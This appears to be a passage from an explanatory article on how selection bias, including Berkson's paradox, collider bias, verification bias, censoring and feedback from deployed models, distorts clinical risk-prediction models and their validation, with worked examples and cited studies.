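The argument goes back to Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, who pointed out in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) that two diseases can be unrelated in the population but associated among hospital patients. One of his examples used diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) reproduce his figures in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*. In an imaginary population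 of 10 million, 3% of people with diabetes have cholecystitis, and so do 3% of people without diabetes. In the hospital, 28 of 576 patients with diabetes have cholecystitis (4.9%), compared with 1,326 of 40,362 patients without diabetes (3.3%).

Berkson's numbers were hypothetical, and epidemiologists argued for decades about what they meant. *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014) is a guide to those disputes. Empirical support came slowly because hospital records leave out people who were never admitted. In *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues (1978) looked for the bias in household surveys, which also include those people.

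Electronic records have made the problem more widespread, since they include only people who have used health care. Weiskopf and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 invented patients, among whom gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Across all the patients, the risk ratio is 1.0. Among the 1,427 who attended the rheumatology clinic, it is 0.11, which would wrongly suggest that gout prevents nearly nine in ten cases of rheumatoid arthritis.

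The students could make the same mistake without making clinic attendance a criterion. If they counted gout only when a test of joint fluid had confirmed it, they would mostly select clinic patients, because rheumatologists do that test more often than family doctors. Developers of risk models do something similar when they require a complete set of blood results. This indirectly selects sicker patients, who tend to have more data in their records.

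### When the false association is positive, negative or absent

The false association in Berkson's paradox can be positive or negative, depending on how the two conditions combine to affect admission. Popular accounts usually describe a negative association, in which each condition seems to protect against the other, but the association in Berkson's figures for diabetes and cholecystitis is positive.

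The selection formula gives the exact rule. Writing it once for patients with a risk factor (x=1) and once for patients without it (x=0), and dividing one by the other, gives the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome with the factor divided by the odds without it:

odds ratio among included patients = true odds ratio × interaction

interaction = [P(S=1 | x=1, Y=1) × P(S=1 | x=0, Y=0)] / [P(S=1 | x=1, Y=0) × P(S=1 | x=0, Y=1)]

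Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof of this well-known result. The interaction measures whether the two effects on selection multiply. Suppose the factor alone doubles the chance of inclusion and the outcome alone triples it. If having both makes inclusion six times as likely, the interaction is 1 and the odds ratio is right. The bias is positive if having both raises the chance more than sixfold, and negative if it raises it less.

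In Berkson's figures, people with only diabetes are 1.39 times as likely to be in the hospital sample as people with neither diabetes nor cholecystitis, and people with only cholecystitis are 1.10 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.53 for people with both diseases, but their actual ratio is 2.30. The interaction is 2.30 divided by 1.53, or 1.50, which is the odds ratio between the two diseases in the hospital data.

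Nguyen and colleagues adapt a second example from Berkson with different chances of selection. The hospital sample includes 0.5% of people with neither disease, 5.5% of those with only diabetes, 3% of those with only cholecystitis and 10.2% of those with both. Diabetes alone raises the chance of selection 11-fold and cholecystitis alone raises it sixfold, so having both would need to raise it 66-fold (11 × 6) to avoid bias. Having both raises it only about 20-fold, which gives an odds ratio of 0.31 in the sample. The two unrelated diseases therefore look strongly negatively associated here, although they look positively associated in the other hospital sample.

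In Example B, the interaction between severity and asthma is 0.125, because asthma makes a mild case eight times as likely to be admitted but doesn't change the chance for a severe one. Hospital admission probably tends to work like this, because when doctors already admit nearly all severe cases, another reason for admission can greatly raise the chance only for mild ones. Any trait that makes doctors more cautious, such as old age, pregnancy or living alone, should then look safer in hospital records than it is.

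Asthma would not be falsely associated with severity if hospitals admitted 90% of severe and 15% of mild cases with asthma, and 30% and 5% of those without it. Asthma would triple the chance of admission at both levels of severity, and 40% of the admitted patients in each group would be severe cases. That 40% risk would still be far too high to use outside the hospital, where only 10% of cases are severe. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, likewise show that when the interaction is 1, as it is here, the odds ratio is unbiased but the risk ratio can still be biased.

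A trait that makes admission less likely usually makes hospitalized patients who have it look more prone to severe infection than they are. Suppose that hospitals admit 60% of severe and 5% of mild cases from nursing homes, but 90% of severe and 20% of mild cases from elsewhere. Severe cases are then 12 times as likely as mild ones to be admitted from nursing homes, but only 4.5 times as likely from elsewhere. Among hospitalized patients, the odds ratio between living in a nursing home and severe infection is therefore 2.7 times (12 ÷ 4.5) its true value.

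Researchers can sometimes use these rules without knowing the exact chances of selection. Jiang and Ding discuss a study of sudden infant death that found an odds ratio of 1.42 for mothers who had taken antibiotics during pregnancy. If both the antibiotics and the death made inclusion more likely, and their joint effect on inclusion was no more than multiplicative, the true odds ratio was at least 1.42. This conclusion depends on those assumptions, which researchers cannot test with the study's own data.

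### How large is the bias in practice?

Many epidemiologists accept that selection distorts how common a disease looks but doubt that it has much effect on associations, especially in cohort studies, which recruit people and follow them over time. *Collider scope*, some of whose authors had argued that the effect might be modest, tested this with a simulation loosely based on UK Biobank. That study invited about 9 million people and enrolled about 500,000 volunteers. In the simulation, a genetic score had no true association with an outcome, but the outcome and a trait linked to the score both made people less likely to take part.

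In the strongest scenario, each standard deviation increase in the trait or the outcome multiplied the odds of not taking part by 1.8. Each standard deviation increase in the score then appeared to lower the outcome by 0.008 standard deviations. The sample was so large that none of the 100 simulated studies had a confidence interval that included the true value of zero. But the error is negligible for predicting an individual patient's risk. It was small partly because the score affected participation only through the trait.

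Gkatzionis and colleagues measured the bias in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which had data on the people who dropped out. The study recruited pregnant women in the west of England in the early 1990s and has followed their families since. A child's sex is random at conception, so it should be unrelated to the mother's education, and in the full study the two showed no clear association. At age 20, only 22% of sons and 36% of daughters answered a questionnaire. Among the families of those who answered, the odds that the child was a son were about 12% higher with each step up in the mother's education, and about 14% lower if she had smoked before pregnancy.

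Selection multiplied the odds ratio for education by 1.14 and the one for smoking by 0.82. The theory worked well, since the factors predicted from the corresponding interactions were 1.14 and 0.79. All six maternal traits in the analysis predicted who returned the questionnaire, but only education and smoking showed clear evidence of an interaction. The bias in the other four was small, so a trait can strongly predict participation without causing much bias. Losing most of the participants changed these odds ratios by less than a quarter, whereas selection in Example B cuts the odds ratio for death with asthma from 1 to 0.29.

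A surprising association in selected data, including the one between asthma and pneumonia, is not proof of collider bias. Among patients with some diseases, obese people seem to live longer. Collider bias is a popular explanation for this "obesity paradox", because obesity affects who gets the disease. Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, concluded that the bias explains only part of the pattern. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, a review, contrasts their finding that the bias is small with work by Banack and Kaufman showing that it can worsen confounding by smoking. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025), in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, simulated the opposite pattern in prostate cancer, where heavier men are less often diagnosed but more often die of the disease, and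 also found the bias too weak to explain it.

Even a representative sample can produce a false association. Richiardi, Pearce and colleagues (2019) argue in *Baseline selection on a collider* that every population is the product of selection, because people die, emigrate and immigrate for reasons related to their health. In their view, the key question is whether researchers can identify and control for the relevant risk factors. In Examples A and B that factor is severity, and the false association exists only because nobody recorded it.

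The bias becomes large when selection depends strongly on severity, when a predictor changes the chance of inclusion much more for mild cases than for severe ones, and when the unrecorded part of severity strongly predicts death. Gkatzionis and colleagues found in simulations that the bias also tends to grow as the share of people included shrinks. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* shows that selection alone could make smoking appear strongly protective.

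Selection into cohort studies is usually much weaker than selection into hospital. About 11% of UK Biobank's volunteers smoked, compared with 19% of the general population, a difference that Munafò and colleagues express as an odds ratio of 1.9. In Example B, a severe infection raises the odds of admission about 170-fold for people without asthma. Real doctors can't separate severe from mild cases that cleanly, but they try to, in line with guidelines. We can therefore learn little about models trained on hospital admissions from the reassuring results of cohort studies.

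## Why does a held-out test set not reveal the error?

In Example A, doctors transferred most of the severely ill patients who had the risk factor, so those patients were missing from the records before the data were randomly split. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the error because the training set and the test set both lack the same kind of patients.

Held-out data are meant to detect overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance features of its training records and is a serious problem when records are few. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) trained models of death after injury on samples from a trial with 20,207 patients, using four useful predictors and ten unrelated to death. With the whole trial, the AUC was 0.815. Models trained on small samples and tested on the same patients had AUCs from 0.7 to just under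 1. Testing on other patients from the trial exposes this kind of overestimate. But Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", because both come from the same source.

A short formula shows which model does best on held-out data. Suppose that a fraction p of the included patients with certain predictors die, and that a model gives them all a predicted risk of q. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. For these patients, its expected value is:

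p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A model therefore gets the best expected score by predicting the recorded risk, P(Y=1 | x, S=1), even if the true risk, P(Y=1 | x), is much higher. Ranking patients by recorded risk also gives the best expected AUC on held-out data.

In Example A, the held-out patients with the factor die at a rate of about 3.75%, like those in the training data. A model that predicts 3.75% therefore looks perfectly calibrated, although the true risk in the target population is 13.2%. A model that predicted the true risk would look badly wrong, because it would predict 42 deaths among the 320 held-out patients with the factor when only 12 occurred. Its Brier score for these patients would be 0.045, compared with 0.036 for the model that predicts 3.75%. The held-out AUC is also slightly better for the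 wrong model. If the factor is the only predictor, ranking patients without it as the riskier group gives an AUC of 0.504 on the held-out data and 0.43 in the target population. The correct ranking, with the factor as the higher risk, gives 0.496 on the held-out data and 0.57 in the target population.

A random split also does not reveal that treatment lowered the recorded risk, because the held-out patients received the same care as the training patients.

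### More data, repeated splits and agreement between models

In Example A, the 640 patients with the factor give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 5.2% for their risk. With 64,000 such patients, the interval would narrow to 3.6% to 3.9% but still exclude the true risk of 13.2%. The true risk is about 13 standard errors from the estimate with 640 patients and about 126 with 64,000. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) gives the general rule for election polls: if the sampled fraction and the selection bias stay the same, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

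In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) could measure such an error because official vaccination counts existed. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited much more carefully, was off by 4.2 points. The Facebook survey also ranked states poorly by vaccination rate in March, though it had improved by May.

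Bradley and colleagues split the error of an average into three factors:

error = correlation between inclusion and outcome × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of the outcome

N is the size of the population and n is the number of people recorded. For the patients with the factor in Example A, N is 1,000, n is 640 and the correlation between inclusion and death is −0.37. The formula gives an error of −9.45 percentage points, the difference between 13.2% and 3.75%. Recording ten times as many patients from a population ten times as large would not change the error.

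The same analysis gives an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample with the same expected squared error. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. By the same reasoning, the 640 patients in Example A give about the same expected squared error as 13 patients chosen at random.

Testing the model repeatedly doesn't help either. In cross-validation, developers divide the records into groups, often ten, then train on all but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each group. In bootstrapping, they draw many new samples from the records, in which the same patient can appear more than once, and train a model on each. Collins and colleagues recommend both methods because they make better use of the data than a single split. But neither method adds patients who were missing from the original records. The narrow error bars from bootstrapping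 measure how much the result would vary between samples selected in the same way.

Agreement between algorithms is equally weak evidence. The eight pneumonia models of the 1990s had nearly the same error rates, as expected when good methods all estimate the recorded risk. If that risk is wrong for the target population, better algorithms will agree more closely on the wrong figure.

### Predictions for patients unlike any in the data

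A model also predicts a risk for kinds of patients absent from its training data, because its formula accepts any values of the predictors. Suppose developers train two models on patients aged 50 to 80, and that 80-year-olds have a 10% risk of death. A logistic regression in which the odds double with each decade predicts a risk of about 31% at age 100. A decision tree whose oldest group is "over 75" gives a 100-year-old the average risk of that group, perhaps 9%. This difference comes entirely from the shapes of the formulas, since the training data included no one over 80.

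Neural networks can also make the problem hard to notice. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a constant. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For a model that predicts death, that guess is roughly the average death rate in its training data. The model could therefore give an average risk to a patient unlike any in the records.

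A model may not be any less certain about unfamiliar patients. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested this with models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The researchers left certain groups out of training, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether measures of uncertainty could later identify them. Nearly all the measures failed, except when the group left out was newborns, who differed most from the training patients. When the researchers multiplied one input by up to 10,000, as a data error might, most of the neural networks became more confident.

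Better detection would help with patients whose recorded values are unusual, but not in Example A. Nobody recorded severity there, so a severe case with the factor looks exactly like the hundreds of mild cases with the factor in the data.

### How selection changes measured performance

A held-out test set can misstate a model's performance even when the model's predicted risks are correct. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) showed this in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. They simulated 10,000 patients with two predictors and gave the model the exact formula that generated the outcomes, so its predicted risks were correct for everyone. They then hid some patients' outcomes in five different ways and measured performance on the remaining patients.

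Three of their measures depend on the cut-off above which the model flags a patient, here a predicted risk of 50%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it doesn't flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

| Patients whose outcomes are known | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity (each) | Positive predictive value | Apparent calibration |
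|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly those who are hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly those who are easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All without the outcome, half of those with it | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.61 | Risk looks overstated |
| All with the outcome, half of those without it | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Risk looks understated |

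Selection that depended on the predictors distorted the AUC but not calibration, and selection that depended on the outcome did the reverse. Developers who report only one of these measures could easily miss the problem.

In practice, the danger of being misled by a held-out test set is greater than the table suggests, because Corbin and colleagues kept the correct model fixed. They point out that a model fitted to the selected patients could look well calibrated while misjudging risk in the full population. Their simulations also didn't include cases where selection on unrecorded severity affects some kinds of patients more than others. Example A has this kind of selection, and both its AUC and its calibration are misleading.

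Corbin and colleagues also studied selection caused by using the model itself. They trained neural networks on Stanford records to predict whether three common laboratory tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium) would give abnormal results. They trained each network on 40,000 tests ordered between 2015 and 2018 and evaluated it on 10,000 from 2020. They then simulated an alert that advised doctors not to order a test when the model predicted the result with high confidence. If doctors follow this advice, later data include only the tests with uncertain predictions. The measured AUC was up to 20% below the true value, so a hospital might scrap a model that was working as intended.

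Their solution was to withhold the alert at random, for example in 5% of the cases that would trigger it. Each of these cases then counts 20 times, to represent itself and 19 cases in which doctors did not order the test. This recovered the true AUC in the simulations, though the estimates became less precise as the hospital withheld fewer alerts. The method works because the hospital sets the chance of seeing each result. Nobody knows that chance when doctors use their own judgement to decide which patients to send home or transfer.

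### Verification bias in diagnostic tests

An older form of this problem occurs in studies of diagnostic tests. Confirming a disease may require a biopsy or another invasive procedure, which doctors mostly do when a simpler test is positive. The simpler test's accuracy then looks different among patients who had the procedure than among everyone tested. Begg and Greenes called this verification bias in 1983 and published a method to correct for it.

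*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates this bias with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it is positive for 80 people with the disease and 90 without it. Doctors verify the diagnosis in all 170 people with a positive test but in only 83 of the 830 with a negative one, and two of those 83 have the disease. Among the verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 98% (80 of 82) and specificity 47% (81 of 171).

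Begg and Greenes's correction applies the disease rates among verified patients to everyone with the same test result. If T+ and T− are a positive and a negative test, and D is the disease:

sensitivity = P(D | T+) × P(T+) / [P(D | T+) × P(T+) + P(D | T−) × P(T−)]

In the example, 80 of the 170 people with a positive test have the disease. Two of the 83 verified people with a negative test have it, which scales up to 20 of all 830 people with a negative test. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 80 out of 100, which matches the true value, and the same method gives the correct specificity of 90%.

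The correction assumes that only the test result influences who gets verified. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to verify, the disease rates at each test result become biased too. In a study that Alonzo describes, 487 emergency patients with chest pain had a heart ultrasound under stress, but only 78 of them went on to have the X-ray examination that can confirm coronary disease. The ultrasound's apparent sensitivity was 74.1%, and the correction lowered it to 24.0%.

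The corrected figure may be as misleading as the first one. Of the 407 patients with a negative ultrasound, doctors sent only 28 for the X-ray, and 15 of those had coronary disease. The correction assumes that more than half of the other 379 had it too. But doctors probably chose those 28 because something else about them was worrying. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% (if all 379 had the disease and none of the 30 unverified patients with a positive test did) to 83% (if the reverse was true).

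Even when the assumption holds, the correction can depend on a few patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 patients in which doctors verify the disease status of 40 who tested negative. If two of the 40 have the disease, the corrected sensitivity is 77%, but if only one does, it is 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the true AUC was 0.75 and doctors verified 10% of the participants. The middle 95% of the corrected AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

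A risk model tested only on patients with known outcomes has the same problem as the simpler test, and the data needed to correct it are also missing. The correction in Alonzo's example uses the test results of the 747 people whom nobody verified. A file of hospital admissions contains nothing about people who stayed at home, so it can't show how many there were or what risk the model would have given them.

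### When external validation helps

External validation can reveal the error if the new data include the kinds of patients who were missing. Suppose the developers in Example A test their model at a second hospital. If its doctors transfer patients in the same way, the observed death rate among patients with the factor will again be 3.75%, and the model will look accurate. If the hospital instead transfers half of its severe cases, regardless of the factor, the observed rate will be 9.0%. The developers will notice an error but still underestimate the true risk of 13.2%. They could see the full error only at a hospital that keeps everyone or in a study that follows the transferred patients.

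The distance between the training and test hospitals is a poor guide to how demanding a validation is. Collins and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model that its developers tested by leaving out each of nine UK regions in turn, with 74,944 patients in total. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This is good evidence that the model works in hospitals across the country, but it is no evidence about people at home, because all the patients were in hospital. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) applied a heart model from China at an American hospital. Its AUC was 0.687 among patients selected for invasive testing, but 0.517 for later cardiac events among untested patients.

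A change in how patients are selected can also make an error obvious. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a model from specialist referral centres that severely overestimated risk when applied in ordinary hospitals. The patients there were older and had more risk factors, but fewer of them had the outcome. However, a model can also perform worse merely because the new patients are harder to predict. In simulations by Corbin and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 for this reason.

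Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that researchers should first decide which patients and setting a model is for, and then test it on data that match. If the development data already represent those patients and are large enough, a careful internal validation may suffice. Sperrin and colleagues call any mismatch between the test data and the intended use a "validation gap" and ask researchers to describe it. By this standard, a model for deciding whom to admit needs a test on all patients considered for admission, including those sent home. Another set of inpatients would still leave out the patients sent home, even if it came from the hospital that plans to use the model.

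The data needed to reveal the error often don't exist. Liu and colleagues trained models on emergency patients from one Boston hospital. For high blood pressure and diabetes, they could compare the models' performance there with that in All of Us, a research programme that recruits people across the United States, because both data sets record these conditions. All of Us did not record death in hospital, so for that outcome they could only estimate an upper limit on the error, and even this required outside information about the wider population.

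### When the selection stays the same

A held-out test set correctly measures how well a model predicts if doctors use the model only on patients selected in the same way as those in the data. Selection bias can even improve predictions for these patients. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model developed in London to predict who will test positive for COVID-19. The model should also work well in North East England if the same things lead people to get tested there. An association that exists only among tested people is still useful for predicting their results, but the model will do worse at predicting infection in the whole population.

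In Example A, a ward doctor who replaced 3.75% with 13.2% would make worse predictions for the patients who remain after the transfers. Removing a surprising association because it isn't causal can therefore harm a model used only to rank current inpatients.

This defence depends on the selection staying the same after doctors start using the model. It is reasonable for a model that helps staff decide which inpatients to check more often, as long as admissions and transfers continue as before. It fails for a model that helps staff decide whom to admit or transfer, because using it changes which patients are on the ward.

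## What changes when the sickest patients are filtered out?

Developers usually exclude sicker patients as a side effect of rules about data quality or timing, rather than explicitly for being too ill. Some of the clearest evidence comes from COVID-19 records, because one research team built many versions of the same study population and compared the models trained on each.

### Sixteen versions of one study population

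Haghighathoseini (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, used the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which combines the records of about 22 million patients from more than 70 American health care institutions. The models predicted which adults admitted with COVID-19 would die in hospital, based mainly on measurements from their first 48 hours there. Four decisions, each with two plausible options, produced 16 versions of the study population:

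- count only patients with a positive laboratory test, or also those with a diagnosis code for COVID-19
- find hospital stays by searching for words such as "inpatient", or use a variable that N3C had already calculated
- accept a positive test up to 7 days before admission, or up to 10
- keep only patients with an exact time of admission, or also those with just a date

Two more decisions, about records with no identified provider or location, brought the number of versions to 64. For each version, Haghighathoseini trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Haghighathoseini then tested each model on held-out patients from its own version and from the others.

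Across the 64 versions, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 for logistic regression, from 0.66 to 0.78 for random forests and from 0.59 to 0.78 for gradient boosting. The decision about admission time had the most influence of the first four. When all six decisions were considered, it still mattered, as did the rule about providers. These choices affected some demographic groups more than others. The AUC of gradient boosting ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 for White patients and from 0.50 to 0.97 for Asian patients. Logistic regression varied less, from 0.68 to 0.75 for White patients and from 0.71 to 0.81 for Asian patients.

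The widest of these ranges may be unreliable. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the extremes in small groups could be due to chance. Some figures are also hard to reconcile, since gradient boosting reached 0.90 for men and 0.91 for women but never more than 0.78 for both together. Readers also can't tell from a range of AUCs whether a rule removed sicker or healthier patients.

An earlier paper from the same team, *Does Cohort Selection Affect Machine Learning from Clinical Data?* (Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues), shows that requiring an exact admission time removed sicker patients, although the rule isn't based on severity. Of 303,418 patients, 124,985 had an exact time. The death rate was 15.5% in the full group and 13.05% among those with an exact time, so about 17% of the removed patients must have died. *Selection Bias from Data Processing in N3C* (Haghighathoseini,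 Qodrati and colleagues) reports that the rule eliminated much of the data from Indiana. The rule may therefore have excluded whole hospitals that supplied only dates, in which case the gap in death rates reflects differences between hospitals, not how any one hospital handled its sickest patients.

The researchers tested their models on both the patients the rule removed and those it kept. The table shows the range of AUCs across the three algorithms.

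| Tested on | Trained only on patients with an exact time | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All kept patients | 0.75–0.76 | 0.74 |
| All removed patients | 0.68–0.70 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Hispanic patients, kept | 0.77–0.78 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Hispanic patients, removed | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Non-Hispanic patients, kept | 0.74–0.75 | 0.73 |
| Non-Hispanic patients, removed | 0.65–0.70 | 0.70–0.73 |

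Developers with only the filtered records would have seen an AUC of 0.75 or 0.76 and no sign of a problem. The same models did clearly worse on the removed patients. Most of the gap came from leaving those patients out of training rather than from their being harder to predict, since models trained on everyone reached 0.73 or 0.74 for them.

The filtered records would also have misled anyone checking the models for fairness. The models seemed to work better for Hispanic patients than for others in those records, but they worked worse for Hispanic patients among those removed. The test included about 2,000 removed Hispanic patients, so the random forest's fall from 0.78 to 0.59 is unlikely to be due to chance.

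Calibration also worsened when the researchers applied a model to patients from outside the version of the data it was trained on. Logistic regression and random forests overstated risk in general, probably because the researchers had given deaths and survivors equal total weight in training, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from selection. The effect is much milder than in Example A, where the filter made a dangerous factor look protective.

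### Early deaths, missing results and transfers

The versions in the earlier paper all required a stay of at least 48 hours, so comparing them can't show the effect of leaving out early deaths. To illustrate that effect, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients arrive with very low blood pressure, and that 30 of them die, 20 within the first 48 hours. Of the other 900, 45 die, five of them within 48 hours. The risk on arrival is 30% with low blood pressure and 5% without it. Excluding the early deaths leaves 10 deaths among 80 patients (12.5%) and 40 among 895 (4.5%). The risk with low blood pressure now appears to be less than three times the risk without it, when it is actually six times as high.

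A rule about length of stay also removes people who recover and go home within two days, so it could raise or lower the overall death rate in the data.

Many developers drop every patient who lacks a value for some predictor, a method called complete-case analysis. *Myocardial Injury and Predictors of In-Hospital Mortality in Severe or Critical COVID-19* did this in a cohort of 172 patients, and the excluded patients had died more often than the included ones. The researchers then filled in the missing values with statistical estimates and repeated the analysis. The results for age and for LDH, a blood marker of tissue damage, hardly changed, but the associations of death with lung damage on CT scans and with existing heart disease were less robust. With so few patients, this is weak evidence about any single predictor, but it shows that the same exclusion can affect some predictors but not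 others.

Excluding patients with missing results can also remove the healthiest ones. The Swiss study *Development and validation of a prognostic COVID-19 severity assessment (COSA) score* excluded 379 of 577 people with a positive test, mostly visitors to an outpatient testing site who had no laboratory data. In the training group, 12.6% died, compared with 1.1% of COVID-19 patients nationally. Whether the exclusion removes healthier or sicker patients probably depends on why the results are missing. At a walk-in testing site, usually nobody thought blood tests were necessary, whereas on a ward for critically ill patients, the patient may have died or left before staff could do the test. Developers can't tell which from the exclusion rule alone, so they should compare the outcomes of excluded and included patients wherever they know them.

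The outcome is often unknown for patients who leave the hospital early. *Standardized LDH-to-lymphocyte ratio improves early mortality prediction* reports this problem in a model for a severe viral fever. Many of the patients lost within 15 days were critically ill, and their families had stopped treatment or moved them to another hospital, sometimes because of the cost. The researchers tested two extreme assumptions about these patients' outcomes. The model sorted patients into risk groups in much the same way under both, but it performed worse when all the lost patients were counted as deaths. Because many of them were so ill, the model's true performance may well be closer to that weaker result. Other developers could easily run the same check.

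### Patients still in hospital when data collection ended

Like the first hurried COVID-19 models, some later ones excluded patients who had neither died nor gone home. In the final version of their review, which covers 606 prognostic models and validations, Wynants and colleagues give this exclusion as one reason why death rates among hospitalized patients ranged from 8% to 46%.

Besides inflating the death rate, this exclusion can make a trait that only slows recovery look like a risk factor for death. Suppose that 20 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger patients die, all within two weeks. When data collection ends, all 80 younger survivors have gone home, but only 40 of the 80 older survivors have. Excluding the 40 still in hospital raises the recorded risk for older patients to 20 out of 60 (33%), while the risk for younger patients stays at 20 out of 100 (20%), although the true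 risk was 20% in both groups.

The usual remedy is censoring, which uses a patient's record up to a certain date and treats everything afterwards as unknown. *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction* kept 15,460 patients who were still in hospital and censored them at the date of data extraction or at 90 days, whichever came first. This works reasonably well because the extraction date is unrelated to how ill any patient is.

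Censoring patients when they go home is different, because doctors discharge people who are getting better. *Informative Censoring* warns that this biases hospital estimates of COVID-19 mortality, since the patients who remain tend to be older and sicker. Suppose five of 100 patients die in the first week, 80 then go home and recover, and six of the remaining 15 die later. The true death rate is 11%. An analysis that censors people at discharge assumes that the 80 would have died at the same 40% rate as the 15 who stayed, so it estimates survival at 95% × 60%, or 57%, and the death rate at 43%.

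The English study counted discharge as a separate outcome. It also used linked death records to reclassify people who died within 14 days of discharge, partly because some patients go home for palliative care. These 9,933 deaths made up 19.1% of all deaths observed.

### How a model in use hides its own high-risk patients

Once doctors use a model, it can change the records that developers use to train the next one. Suppose patients with a certain set of symptoms have a 40% risk of death under usual care, and a model flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Doctors act on four out of five alerts, and early treatment halves the risk, so the death rate in this group falls to 24%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version predicts 24% and no longer flags such patients.

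Most of these patients are still in the data, and their recorded risk is low because they were treated, as may have happened with asthma patients in the pneumonia project. Selection adds to the error if flagged patients are transferred to intensive care or another hospital and the new training data cover only the original ward.

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked, then measured specificity with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

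In the first scenario, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. If its specificity had started at 80%, false alarms per 1,000 survivors would rise from 200 to between about 270 and 510. Specificity falls because the new records include patients who looked like those who die but survived thanks to treatment. A model trained on these records separates the two groups less well, so it has to flag many more people to catch the same share of deaths.

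In the second scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and developers later trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. Using one model can therefore damage the training data for another. In the third scenario, doctors used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) adds that models trained on the altered data did worse than the original in every scenario.

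The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on the model and how well the treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. If doctors mostly ignore a model, or the treatment does little, the model's replacement loses almost no performance.

Repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth, a risk that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls model oscillation. In the example with the 30% threshold, the retrained model stops flagging the patients, so doctors return to usual care and the death rate goes back to 40%. The next retraining restores the alert. No prediction can be stable, because any prediction above 30% leads to a death rate of 24% and any prediction below 30% leads to a death rate of 40%.

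Predictions would settle if doctors' use of early treatment rose gradually with predicted risk. If the share of patients they treat early is twice the predicted risk, successive models predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and settle at about 29%. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that retraining settles in this way when a model has little influence on its data. Hardt also proves that suitably constrained retraining converges on the direction of any part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence. In a linear model, this direction is the relative size of the predictors' weights, so the result doesn't guarantee the right level of risk. The stable prediction of 29% is correct only while doctors treat 57% of these patients early. A doctor deciding whether to treat one of them early needs to know the risk without early treatment, which is 40%.

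Older records can help because they include patients from before the model was in use. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites research in which retraining on the full history was less affected by feedback than updating on recent data alone. In the example, equal numbers of old and new records would give a predicted risk of 32%, just high enough to keep the alert. The old records become less useful as treatments and patients change.

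### A national risk score in Scotland

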